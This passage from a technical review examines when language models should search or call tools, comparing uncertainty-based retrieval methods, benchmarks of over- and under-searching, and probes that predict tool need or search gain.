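Never searching gets 56 questions right and always searching gets 63. Searching only when the score is below 0.5 gets 64 right with 40 searches, and raising the threshold to 0.8 gets 66 right with 60 searches. At the earlier prices of 20 cents for a right answer and 1 cent for a search, the two extra right answers are worth 40 cents and the 20 extra searches cost 20 cents, so 0.8 is the better threshold. The system therefore searches for the composer of *The Wreckers*. Among questions with similar scores, searching raises the chance of a right answer from 30% to 60%.

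Searching helps most in the third row, not the last. Questions on which the model's answers vary widely are often hard to look up too.

Real systems usually replace exact agreement with a measure of overlapping words, so that "Ethel Smyth" and "Dame Ethel Smyth" count as similar. An alternative that needs only one draft is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

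H = −Σ p log₂ p

If two possible next tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.08 bits. A system can average the entropy over the whole answer or take the highest value. Calculating entropy requires access to the model's probabilities, while comparing sampled answers requires only the text.

### Hidden states and learned boundaries

A model can look less certain than it is when its answers say the same thing in different words. *SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid this by comparing the model's internal states instead of its words. It samples 20 continuations and takes the activations from a middle layer at the end of each one. It then puts the similarities between every pair of these states in a table called a Gram matrix and computes the determinant, which grows as the states spread apart. For two states of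 length 1 with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is about 0.10 when c is 0.95 and 0.96 when c is 0.2. SeaKR searches if the determinant is above a threshold.

SeaKR also uses this score after the search. It has the model read each of the top three passages separately and keeps the one that leaves the model least uncertain. On a set of questions that require combining facts, the whole system scored 36.0 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, against 30.0 for DRAGIN. But Yao and colleagues found that choosing how to use the results contributed more than deciding when to retrieve. Picking the passage that most reduces uncertainty is also risky, because a clear but wrong passage could greatly reduce it.

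In *KBM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a "knowledge boundary model" to predict whether a language model knows the answer to a question, and to trigger retrieval only when it doesn't. In tests on 11 English and Chinese datasets, this substantially reduced the share of questions that needed retrieval for the best results. An earlier version, *KBM* (2024), includes a useful control that picks questions to search at random. A method that searches for half of all questions should do better than searching for a random half if its signal is any help in deciding when to search.

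The simplest alternative to training is to ask the model whether it can answer. Lv, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Whether LLMs Know If They Know*, tested this on 6,000 trivia questions, half of which the model could answer. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 replied "true" more than 95% of the time, and the 13-billion-parameter version replied "false" more than 75% of the time. They were right on 50% and 56% of questions, respectively, about what guessing would achieve. Replacing "true" and "false" with other words changed how often the models replied yes but hardly improved their accuracy.

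Lv and colleagues got better results by showing the model 20 similar questions from its own history, each labeled by whether it had answered correctly, and correcting for its bias toward one label. On TriviaQA, the smaller model then got 68.5% right while searching on half of the questions, compared with 68.7% when it always searched.

*Self-Routing RAG* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trains the decision to search on a comparison between a model's memory and Wikipedia. For each training question, the researchers had a model write five background passages from memory and retrieved five more from Wikipedia. They ranked all ten by how probable each passage made the correct answer, then labelled the question with the source that supplied most of the top five.

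Letting the model write down what it remembers before answering changed the preferred source from Wikipedia to memory in 16% to 39% of training cases, depending on the model. After training, the system multiplies the model's probability for "search" by the share of the 30 most similar training questions for which searching was better. It compares the product with its threshold to decide whether to search. For example, a probability of 0.6 and a share of 18 out of 30 give a product of 0.36. The system searched 29% less often than the strongest earlier method of this type and performed 5.1% better.

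These labels are closer to the search gain than a known-or-unknown label is, because they depend on how useful the retrieved passages were. But they still force a choice between the two sources when neither is good.

### A comparison of 35 methods

Most of these systems were introduced with their own tests, which makes them hard to compare. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues, 2025) tested 8 published systems and 27 general methods of estimating uncertainty on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same keyword search over Wikipedia. It used 500 questions from each of six datasets. Questions in Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA mostly require one fact, while those in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue require combining several.

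To measure self-knowledge, they recorded whether the model could answer each question without retrieval, then calculated how well each method's score separated the known questions from the unknown ones (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance). They also counted each method's searches and calls to the language model. For comparison, they included an "Ideal" system that searches exactly when the model's answer from memory is wrong. The table shows averages over the six datasets, calculated from the paper's results.

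| Method | Right answers | AUROC | Model calls per question | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 32.8% | – | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 38.4% | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average entropy | 39.2% | 0.68 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Similarity of sampled answers | 39.4% | 0.66 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| FLARE | 37.0% | 0.57 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| SeaKR | 37.8% | 0.61 | 13.1 | 1.6 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 40.3% | 0.60 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
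| DRAGIN | 41.1% | 0.52 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Ideal | 47.1% | – | 1.7 | 0.7 |

The simple estimates did best on single-fact questions. On Natural Questions, using the similarity of sampled answers to decide when to search gave 51.2% accuracy with 0.58 searches per question, while the best published system got 49.6% with 0.98. Searching for a random 58% of those questions would have given about 47.5%, nearly four points lower than using the similarity of answers. The best simple estimate was also ahead on SQuAD, and it nearly tied with DRAGIN on TriviaQA.

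On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the best simple method scored 38.4% and DRAGIN scored 45.6%, a wider gap than Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest when they call the results on multi-fact questions comparable. DRAGIN's advantage can't come from detecting when the model needs help, since its AUROC there was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. It searched almost three times per question and rewrote its queries between searches, and some of these questions can't be answered from a single search.

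SeaKR had the opposite problem. Its scores separated known questions from unknown ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78 on TriviaQA, the best of any system in the main comparison. But its threshold was so low that it searched for essentially every question.

The simple methods also save less computation than they appear to. Always searching once takes a single model call, while an uncertainty estimate needs a draft, then a second call if the system decides to search. For the methods that compare sampled answers, the published number of calls is always one plus the number of searches, so it apparently leaves out the extra samples. If a method takes ten samples, it makes many more calls than the published number. Entropy doesn't have this problem because it needs only one draft.

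No method came close to Ideal's average of 47.1%. Even choosing the best uncertainty method separately for each dataset gives 39.9%, which closes only about a sixth of the gap between always searching and Ideal. On HotpotQA, a system that retrieves at every reasoning step came within 2.2 points of Ideal, but that system can search repeatedly and Ideal searches only once. Methods that use only features of the question, such as popularity or question type, did no better. They averaged between 38% and 39% in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025), though they don't need a draft answer.

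A threshold also has to work on questions unlike those used to set it. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained the search decision on one dataset and tested it on another, answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4%. The systems' ability to recognize questions the model could already answer declined more, and they tended to search more often, which partly explains why accuracy fell so little. All these results come from one small model and a basic search method. A stronger model would know more and might be misled less by bad pages, so its best threshold could be very different.

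### When uncertainty is a poor guide

A threshold on k is the right rule if searching works equally well for every question. In that case s is a constant, and the condition for searching, v × (s − k) > c, becomes

k < s − c/v

If s is 0.80 and a search is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 0.05, the system should search whenever k is below 0.75. PopQA comes fairly close to these conditions. Many of its questions are about obscure subjects, but Wikipedia often has the answer, so searching helps most on the questions the model is least likely to answer correctly from memory.

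The rule breaks down when s falls along with k. The results for Ideal make it possible to work out how often this happens. Ideal keeps every right answer from memory and searches for the rest, so its lead over never searching is the share of questions that a search corrects. Its lead over always searching is the share that a search spoils. (This assumes that Ideal switches between the same two sets of answers, which fits its search rates.)

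| Dataset | Right from memory | Right with one search | Search corrects | Search spoils | Ideal searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 16.2% | 11.2% | 55.4% |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 18.4% | 4.8% | 82.4% |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 10.0% | 12.6% | 36.4% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 18.2% | 12.6% | 68.2% |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 17.4% | 5.0% | 71.4% |
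| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 6.4% | 89.4% |

On average, Ideal searches for 67% of questions, but searching produces a right answer for 14% of questions. About four in five of its searches are therefore wasted, even though it judges perfectly whether the model needs help. On MuSiQue, more than nine in ten are wasted. A system that could predict which searches would produce a right answer would get the same accuracy with about a fifth of the searches. Some researchers therefore now try to predict this gain directly, or use reinforcement learning to train the decision to search based on its results.

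A model can also be too uncertain about questions that it answers better from memory than by searching. On WebQuestions, a set of simple factual questions, Lv and colleagues found that the smaller Llama 2 answered 59.8% correctly from memory and 54.0% when it always searched. With FLARE, low-probability tokens triggered a search on 68% of the questions, and the score was 55.5%.

The opposite failure happens when a model is confidently wrong. If it gives the same false answer every time, its agreement score is 1 and no threshold will trigger a search. Facts that have changed since training are an obvious source of such errors, because the old answer may have been correct and common in the training text. On TAQA, a set of time-sensitive questions, always searching raised the smaller model's accuracy from 16.4% to 34.5%. FLARE skipped the search for more than a third of these questions and got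 28.1%. Lv and colleagues' method searched for 92% of them and got 32.9%, helped by past failures on time-sensitive questions and by an instruction to treat words such as "latest" and "currently" as a sign that the model doesn't know.

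## Do models search when they need to, and only then?

In most of the systems described so far, software around the model decides when to search, but commercial assistants usually leave that decision to the model. The model can over-search, running searches that add nothing or do harm, or under-search, answering or giving up when a search would have helped. The acceptable amount of searching depends on the use. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) points out that extra searches that would be wasteful in a casual chat can be justified in medical diagnosis.

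Researchers can count these errors only if they know which questions a model needed help with. A simple approach is to ask about events after the model's training ended.

### News and common knowledge

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, used GPT-4o-mini to write 400 multiple-choice questions. Half are about facts from news articles published on 17 or 18 November 2025, such as which precious metal fell by Rs 3,900 per 10 grams in New Delhi. As far as the researchers knew, all the models they tested had finished training before then. The other half are about common knowledge, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every question has four answers and a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer".

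Five commercial products answered the questions with and without their vendors' search tools. Without search, all five got at least 98.5% of the common-knowledge questions right, so any search on those was unnecessary. The table shows how three of them behaved when they could search. The last four columns cover the news questions and leave out searches that ended in a wrong answer or an abstention.

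| Product | Searched, common knowledge | Searched, news | Searched and right | No search, right | No search, abstained | No search, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 5.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20.4% | 19.9% | 22.0% | 47.1% | 10.5% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched very selectively. Mistral Small was right on 38 of the 39 news questions it searched for, but on most of the others it responded that it didn't have enough information, even though it could have searched. Having the search tool hardly changed its results. Mistral abstained on 43% of the news questions and got 39% right without the tool, and abstained on 47% and got 42% right with it.

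Pathirage and Srijomkwan summarize this behavior in two scores, each between −1 and 1. The Net Awareness Score (NAS) covers the news questions:

NAS = (aware responses − unaware responses) / all news questions

With search available, a response is "aware" if the model searched and got the answer right. It is "unaware" if the model didn't search, unless it answered correctly and gave a reason that matched a reference explanation. Other responses count as zero. The Knowledge Integrity Score (KIS) for the common-knowledge questions adds a point for each correct, well-reasoned answer without a search, subtracts one for each search or abstention, and divides by the number of questions.

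GPT-5 mini scored 0.72 on NAS and 0.79 on KIS, Grok scored 0.73 and 0.76, and Mistral scored −0.51 and 0.80. Mistral's searches add about 0.20 to its NAS, its abstentions and wrong answers without a search subtract 0.58, and correct answers whose reasons another language model rejected subtract another 0.13. The researchers never checked that model's verdicts against human ones. Without those verdicts, all three products have a KIS of at least 0.97, so the table is a better guide than the scores.

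A bug in the researchers' code also kept GPT-5 mini from receiving an instruction meant for every model, which was to search only for current information or obscure facts the model didn't know. Grok did receive this instruction and still searched on 90% of the news questions, so the instruction alone doesn't explain why Mistral searched so little.

The results for the other two products are not usable. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the code counted any response as a search, so it recorded one on all 400 questions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it recorded searches on 64% of the news questions, but 79 of those 124 searches ended in an abstention. In 31 of those abstentions, the model's explanation mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date, which suggests that the search results never reached the final answer. Even for the three products in the table, the researchers read the code and judged the search indicators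 plausible, but did not check them against raw output.

### Words that trigger a search

About 58% of the news questions contain a time cue, such as "2025" or "recent", but only one of the 200 common-knowledge questions does. A model could therefore do fairly well by searching whenever it sees a time cue. GPT-5 mini and Grok searched on 98–99% of the news questions with a time cue and on 77–82% of those without one. Mistral searched on 34% and 2%, respectively. Without time cues, the NAS of the two selective models fell from 0.83–0.85 to 0.57–0.58.

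Time words can't be the whole explanation, though. The common-knowledge questions also lack them, and GPT-5 mini and Grok searched on only 1% of those. The models may have recognized that they didn't know the news facts, or reacted to questions that sound like news. Telling these explanations apart would require adding obscure facts phrased like ordinary quiz questions and famous facts phrased like news reports to the benchmark. The benchmark also contains hardly any facts that the models only partly remember, which are the hardest cases for a search decision.

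Some of the news questions are also guessable. When the models chose to answer them without search, they were right 69–79% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Other questions have no good answer. Some refer to "the article" without naming it, and the answer key for one dates a television premiere to Sunday, 18 November 2025, but that day was a Tuesday. GPT-5 mini and Grok searched and then abstained on 12% of the news questions, and some of those abstentions were probably sensible.

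### What newer models do with real requests

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four newer models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. The models searched on between 14% and 83% of the prompts. A language model then rated each answer's factual accuracy on a scale up to 5.

| Model | Prompts searched | Accuracy with search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts it chose not to search |
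|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Models that know different things should search on different prompts, but knowledge alone seems unlikely to explain a sixfold difference in how often they search. GPT-5.3-chat searched least and gained the most from searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched most, and its answers became slightly more complete but slightly less accurate when it did. The small drop in accuracy could come from errors by the rating model, whose scores were within one point of human raters' scores only 67–77% of the time.

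Amani and colleagues found that models scored higher on prompts they chose to answer without searching, and concluded that the models are good at judging when they don't need to search. But those prompts may have been easier. Because the models were never forced to search on them, the researchers could detect wasted searches but not missed ones. Wu and colleagues compared results with and without tools for every question and found that GPT-5.5 both wasted tool calls and missed ones it needed.

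Companies also tell their models when to search, in instructions that users don't see. Amani and colleagues swapped leaked versions of these instructions between OpenAI models. o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 with its own and 169 with o4-mini's. The instructions affect how often a model searches, but most of the difference between these two comes from the models themselves.

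### Do models use tools less when they know more?

Testing a model only on questions it certainly knows or certainly doesn't know can't show how its behavior changes in between. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) measured this change on mathematics problems, with a tool that runs Python code. "Knowledge" here means being able to solve a problem without running code, so the results may not carry over to factual search. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school problems, and the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a much harder competition.

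In the first experiment, 16 models attempted each problem eight times without the tool and eight times with it. The researchers called a problem "simple" for a model if the model solved it in at least half of its attempts without the tool, and "complex" otherwise. The models often used the tool on simple GSM8K problems, and on average the tool lowered their accuracy on them.

But Zeng and colleagues used the same eight attempts to sort the problems and to supply the baseline, which exaggerates the harm. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem would, by luck, get at least four of eight attempts right on 64% of the problems, and it would average 61% on those. If it tried them again with a tool that has no effect, it would average 50%, so the tool would appear to lower its accuracy by 11 points. On the remaining "complex" problems, the same tool would appear to raise its accuracy by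 19 points.

To remove this distortion, the last column below recombines the two groups, using each group's published accuracy and number of problems.

| Change in GSM8K accuracy with the tool (points) | Simple | Complex | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −4.3 | +5.8 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −11.5 | +51.0 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −16.8 | +35.9 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.6 | +2.2 | −1.5 |
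| Llama 3.2 3B | −49.2 | −14.4 | −43.2 |

The tool lowered these models' overall scores, but usually by less than the "simple" column suggests. Some of the gap between the columns is real, because running code helps with hard problems. At least one result, that 959 of the 1,319 school problems were "complex" for Claude Haiku 4.5, looks like a fault in the test.

The second experiment is much more reliable on this point. The researchers estimated k from 1,024 attempts per problem without the tool, then ran eight attempts with it. An estimate from 1,024 attempts has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, compared with up to 18 for eight attempts. They then grouped the problems by k and counted the tool calls in each group.

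The number of tool calls stayed roughly flat as k rose, when it should have fallen if models called the tool only when they needed it. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without help, and often made none on problems it almost always got wrong. The tool helped it most when k was between 0.2 and 0.4, and tended to hurt above about 0.8. The model's answers also became more consistent as k rose, so comparing samples could have revealed many of the unnecessary calls.

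Zeng and colleagues attribute this to a "knowledge epistemic illusion", in which models underestimate what they can do alone. The flat line doesn't establish that, because the experiment measured only behavior, and a model could represent that it can do a sum and still run code out of habit. The amount of tool use also seems to depend heavily on the setup, since Qwen3-8B averaged only 0.56 calls per simple GSM8K problem in the first experiment.

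### Rewards for right answers alone

Part of the habit may come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If only the final answer earns a reward, tool calls carry no penalty, so c is zero. The rule for when to search, v × (s − k) > c, then becomes s > k, and a call is worth making even if it raises the chance of a right answer by only a hundredth of a percentage point. This explains calls that are nearly useless, but not calls that make a right answer less likely, because those would lower the reward.

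As Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way, its calls per AIME problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8, more than the most it had needed, on average, for a right answer before this stage of training. The researchers tried two remedies.

The first remedy changes the reward. The model attempts each problem 32 times, and a right answer loses 0.05 of its reward for each tool call. The second uses preference training, which trains the model to favor the better of two responses to the same problem. Here the better response was a right answer with at most about one call, and the worse one used many. The table gives accuracy, with calls per problem in brackets. ReTool-32B is an open model that other researchers had trained to use code.

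| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward for right answers only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, calls reduce the reward | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 86.1% (2.2) | 43.3% (1.9) | 26.7% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-8B, preference training | 89.6% (1.6) | 33.3% (1.4) | 33.3% (1.5) |
| ReTool-32B, original | 87.3% (2.5) | 50.0% (3.1) | 36.7% (3.1) |
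| ReTool-32B, preference training | 94.2% (0.5) | 53.3% (1.2) | 43.3% (2.5) |

The new reward cut Qwen2.5-7B's calls by two thirds and lowered its average accuracy by about one point. The model also became more selective, making about eight times as many calls on AIME problems as on school problems. In a 32-billion-parameter version, calls fell by more than half and average accuracy rose slightly.

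Preference training worked well for ReTool-32B, but the evidence is weaker for Qwen3-8B. After training, Qwen3-8B still made about as many calls on school problems as on competition problems. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by ten points, though that exam has only 30 problems. It scored 89.6% on GSM8K, below the 96% it got without a tool in the first experiment. It seems to have learned to make fewer calls more than it learned which calls it needed.

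### Noticing a gap and acting on it

An unnecessary tool call can mean that a model misjudged its own ability, or that it judged correctly and made the call anyway. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two cases in *From Knowing to Acting*, using 1,076 tasks. Of these, 310 require tools, for example to get live data, and 398 are tasks such as translation or summarizing that a model can do alone, although a suitable tool is available. The other 368 combine both kinds.

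In the "knowing" test, the model reads the task and a list of tools and marks each tool as needed or not. In the separate "acting" test, it carries out the task and can call whatever it likes. Both tests compare the set of tools the model chose, X, with the set the task requires, T:

J = (tools in both X and T) / (tools in either X or T)

If a task requires no tools, J is 1 when the model chooses none and 0 otherwise. The benchmark's overall score is the harmonic mean of the average J in each of the two tests, so it is high only if both averages are high.

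On tasks that required tools, all 18 models recognized the need almost every time. GPT-5.5 scored 98% for knowing it needed a tool and 94% for calling one, while GPT-5 scored 97% and 81%. The models found tasks that needed no tools much harder. We can work out from the published results how often models called a tool after saying in the other test that they did or didn't need one.

| Model, on tasks that need no tool | Said no tool was needed | Called one where it had said none was needed | Called one where it had said one was needed |
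|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 67% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 61% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 45% | 94% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 77% | 85% |

The first three models' answers about whether they needed a tool were almost unrelated to whether they called one. Better self-assessment would do little to reduce such calls unless it also affected behavior.

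But calling these tools isn't always a mistake. Someone who gives a model a translation tool and asks for a translation may expect it to use the tool. Li and colleagues also had language models decide from the tool descriptions which tasks needed no tools, without testing whether each model could complete those tasks without tools. Models that called tools more often on these tasks tended to complete more of them, which suggests the tools may have helped. GPT-5.5 called a tool on 67% and completed 87%, while GPT-5 called one on 41% and completed 61%.

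*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines the need for a tool separately for each of four small open models. A model needed a tool for a question if it got the answer wrong at least once in ten attempts without one. This is strict, since a model with a 95% chance of being right on each attempt would be counted as needing a tool 40% of the time. The definition also counts a search as needed even if the search would not have found the answer.

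On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether models repeat common falsehoods, Qwen3-8B searched on 32% of the questions where it needed to and 18% of those where it didn't. It made the wrong decision about searching on 31% of questions, compared with 26% if it had never searched.

The researchers then trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether it needed a tool, and made the model use or skip the tool as the probe predicted. On new arithmetic problems, where the tool was a calculator, this cut Qwen3-8B's wrong decisions from 42% to 9%. On new TruthfulQA questions, where the tool was search, it cut them from 30% to 20%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that most errors arise between recognizing the need for a tool and acting on it. In the final layers, just before the model starts its answer, the direction in the activations that represents need is nearly at right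 angles to the one that predicts a tool call, so need has little influence on the call.

That conclusion fits arithmetic better than factual questions. When the model's action follows the probe exactly, the only errors left are the probe's, and on TruthfulQA there are still about two thirds as many errors as before. Cheng and colleagues note that a long sum looks hard, but the wording of a factual question reveals little about whether a model knows the answer.

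Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found much stronger signals in six open models. Their probes predicted, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, whether a model would fail without a tool on simulated tasks in calculation, knowledge and following procedures. The models still called tools far too often. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive usually reduced necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each call avoided lowered accuracy about 2.5 times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones.

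The researchers got better results by using the probe to choose the model's opening sentence, either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or a statement that it needed one. This cut tool calls by 38% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. But their hard knowledge questions are about invented people, events and games, so a probe could score well just by detecting unfamiliar names. On Search-o1, a benchmark of realistic search tasks, the method cut searches by up to 56% without lowering accuracy, which is the best evidence that the signal is useful beyond such questions.

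## Can a model predict whether a search will help?

A model that judges k correctly still has to estimate s, which also depends on whether anyone has published the answer, whether the search engine finds it, and whether the model reads it correctly. In *When Should Active RAG Retrieve?*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed how much the search itself matters by testing Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same 500 HotpotQA questions and changing only the source of the retrieved paragraphs.

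| Source of the paragraphs | Right from memory | Right with retrieval | Search gain (points) | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few candidates supplied with each question, keyword search | 13.6% | 43.6% | 30.0 | 3.4% |
| A shared pool of 66,635 paragraphs, keyword search | 13.6% | 34.6% | 21.0 | 5.8% |
| The same pool, search by meaning | 13.6% | 38.6% | 25.0 | 3.8% |

The model's memory is the same in all three rows, so self-knowledge alone could not have predicted which gain to expect.

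A model can also make mistakes when it reads what a search returns. Qian and colleagues checked 60 cases in which retrieval seemed to have turned a right answer into a wrong one, and confirmed 52 of them. In most, the model had compared two things incorrectly or switched to the wrong person or thing. The annotators usually attributed the error to how the model used the retrieved paragraphs, not to the paragraphs themselves.

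### Seven models with and without search

Wu and colleagues measured need and gain in six open models and GPT-5.5 on three search tasks and three arithmetic tasks. Each model did every task without the tool, with the tool required, and with the choice of whether to use it.

In the main search task, the model had to write a paragraph about each of 500 names and terms taken from real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o split each paragraph into separate claims and checked them on the web, and the score was the share of claims that were correct. The researchers counted a model as needing help with an item if its paragraph without search scored below about 0.9. They compared this true need, and the true gain from searching, with two signs of what the model itself perceived:

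- *Perceived need*: whether the model said it needed help, when asked without any mention of a search tool.
- *Perceived utility*: whether the model searched when it had the choice.

The last definition treats every search as a prediction that searching will help, although a model might also search out of habit.

The table gives the scores, with the share of items searched in brackets. The hindsight column shows the score a system would get if it could see both results for each item and keep the better one. Wu and colleagues describe this as an upper bound, since no real system has that information in advance.

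| Model | No search | Forced search | Free choice | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
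| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

No model scored higher overall when it could choose whether to search than when it was forced to. Some models did search much less when given the choice.

For GPT-OSS-120B, needing help and gaining from a search were only loosely connected. Wu and colleagues sorted the model's paragraphs into low, middle and high scoring groups. The model needed help with 350 of the 500 items, and searching moved 154 of those to a higher group, left 188 in the same group and moved 8 to a lower one. Of the 150 items the model had already described well, 48 dropped to a lower group after a search.

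One of those 48 was "Sky Blue". Without search, the model described the color and scored 1. The search returned pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and an American women's team called Sky Blue FC. These results led the model to write about the two clubs instead, and it made several mistakes and scored 0.58.

GPT-5.5 did even worse with forced search on 314 short factual questions, such as which country produces Da Hong Pao tea. It got 65% right without search, 57% with forced search and 66% when it could choose whether to search, which it did on 49% of questions. The hindsight chooser got 76% and searched on only 11%. Because each answer is either right or wrong, these figures imply that searching corrected 11% of the answers and turned 19% from right to wrong.

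That result may be due more to the test than to GPT-5.5. On the same questions, forced search raised the small Llama 3.2 3B from 17% to 65%, putting a much weaker model ahead of GPT-5.5. All answers were limited to 512 tokens, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge may make tools look less useful than they are for models that reason at length.

### Probes find need more easily than gain

Wu and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the last-layer activations of the six open models. Some predicted true need, and others predicted whether searching would improve the answer, using either the question alone or the question plus a description of the search tool. For most models, the need classifier was more accurate than the model's own statement about whether it needed help, and the difference was largest for the smaller models.

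The gain was harder to predict. These are the average AUROC scores across the six models:

| Task | Need | Positive gain, from the question | Positive gain, with the tool description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing names and terms | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Questions from real users | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Short factual questions | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The tool description added nothing overall, which makes sense because it describes web search in general but not what a particular search will find.

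Gain was almost as predictable as need on the short factual questions. For the open models, searching corrected most of the wrong answers on this task. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, got 62% wrong from memory, and searching corrected about two thirds of those while making very few right answers wrong. When searching works this reliably, gain depends mostly on need, so a probe that detects need can largely predict gain too. The probes predicted gain much less well on the other two tasks, where searching often didn't improve a poor answer.

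A need probe can still be useful when searches are limited. When only 40% of the names and terms could be searched, using the probe to choose them raised Gemma's score from 0.67 to 0.71 and Qwen3-30B-Instruct's from 0.74 to 0.78. But the baseline was easy to beat. It ran the model's own searches in the order the model requested them until it reached the limit. Because both models requested searches for more than 90% of the items, the baseline in effect searched for whatever came first in the list.

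Most models overspent their search budget even when Wu and colleagues told them the price of a search and how many searches they had left. When the models had to work out the remaining number themselves, none kept its searches under control.

### Judging a search by its results

Search-engine researchers have long studied a version of this problem called query performance prediction, which means estimating how good the results for a query are without anyone marking which documents are relevant. Most predictors are based on patterns in the results. One compares the scores of the top documents with the average score across the collection. Another adds words from the top documents to the query, searches again, and checks how much the two sets of results overlap.

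These predictors usually need the results of at least one search, so a system can't use them to avoid that search. They could still help it decide whether to show the results to the model, or whether to try another search engine.

They aren't very accurate, though. *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction* (Chifu, Déjean and colleagues, 2025) tested ten predictors on four document collections. On a collection of news and government documents, the eight predictors based on keyword search had correlations of 0.34 to 0.46 with the quality of a standard keyword search, so even the best explained only about a fifth of the variation. On a collection of web pages, the correlations for all ten ranged from about −0.17 to 0.16. The collection accounted for about 41% of the variation in how well the predictors worked, and the search method for 2.5%. Using a single predictor to choose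 between two search methods for each query seldom beat using one method throughout.

Even good search results add nothing if the model already knew the answer. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore applies the predictors separately to the improvement that retrieval brings and to the quality of the final answer.

Even the definition of improvement can change what a predictor learns. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) uses a ratio instead of a difference:

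gain = log[(quality with retrieval + ε) / (quality without retrieval + ε)]

Here ε is 10⁻¹², which prevents division by zero. Suppose quality is a score from 0 to 1. With natural logarithms, improving from 0 to 0.1 counts as a gain of 25.3, while improving from 0.1 to 1 counts as only 2.3. A predictor trained on this target would mostly learn to spot answers that score exactly zero, which is closer to measuring need than s − k.

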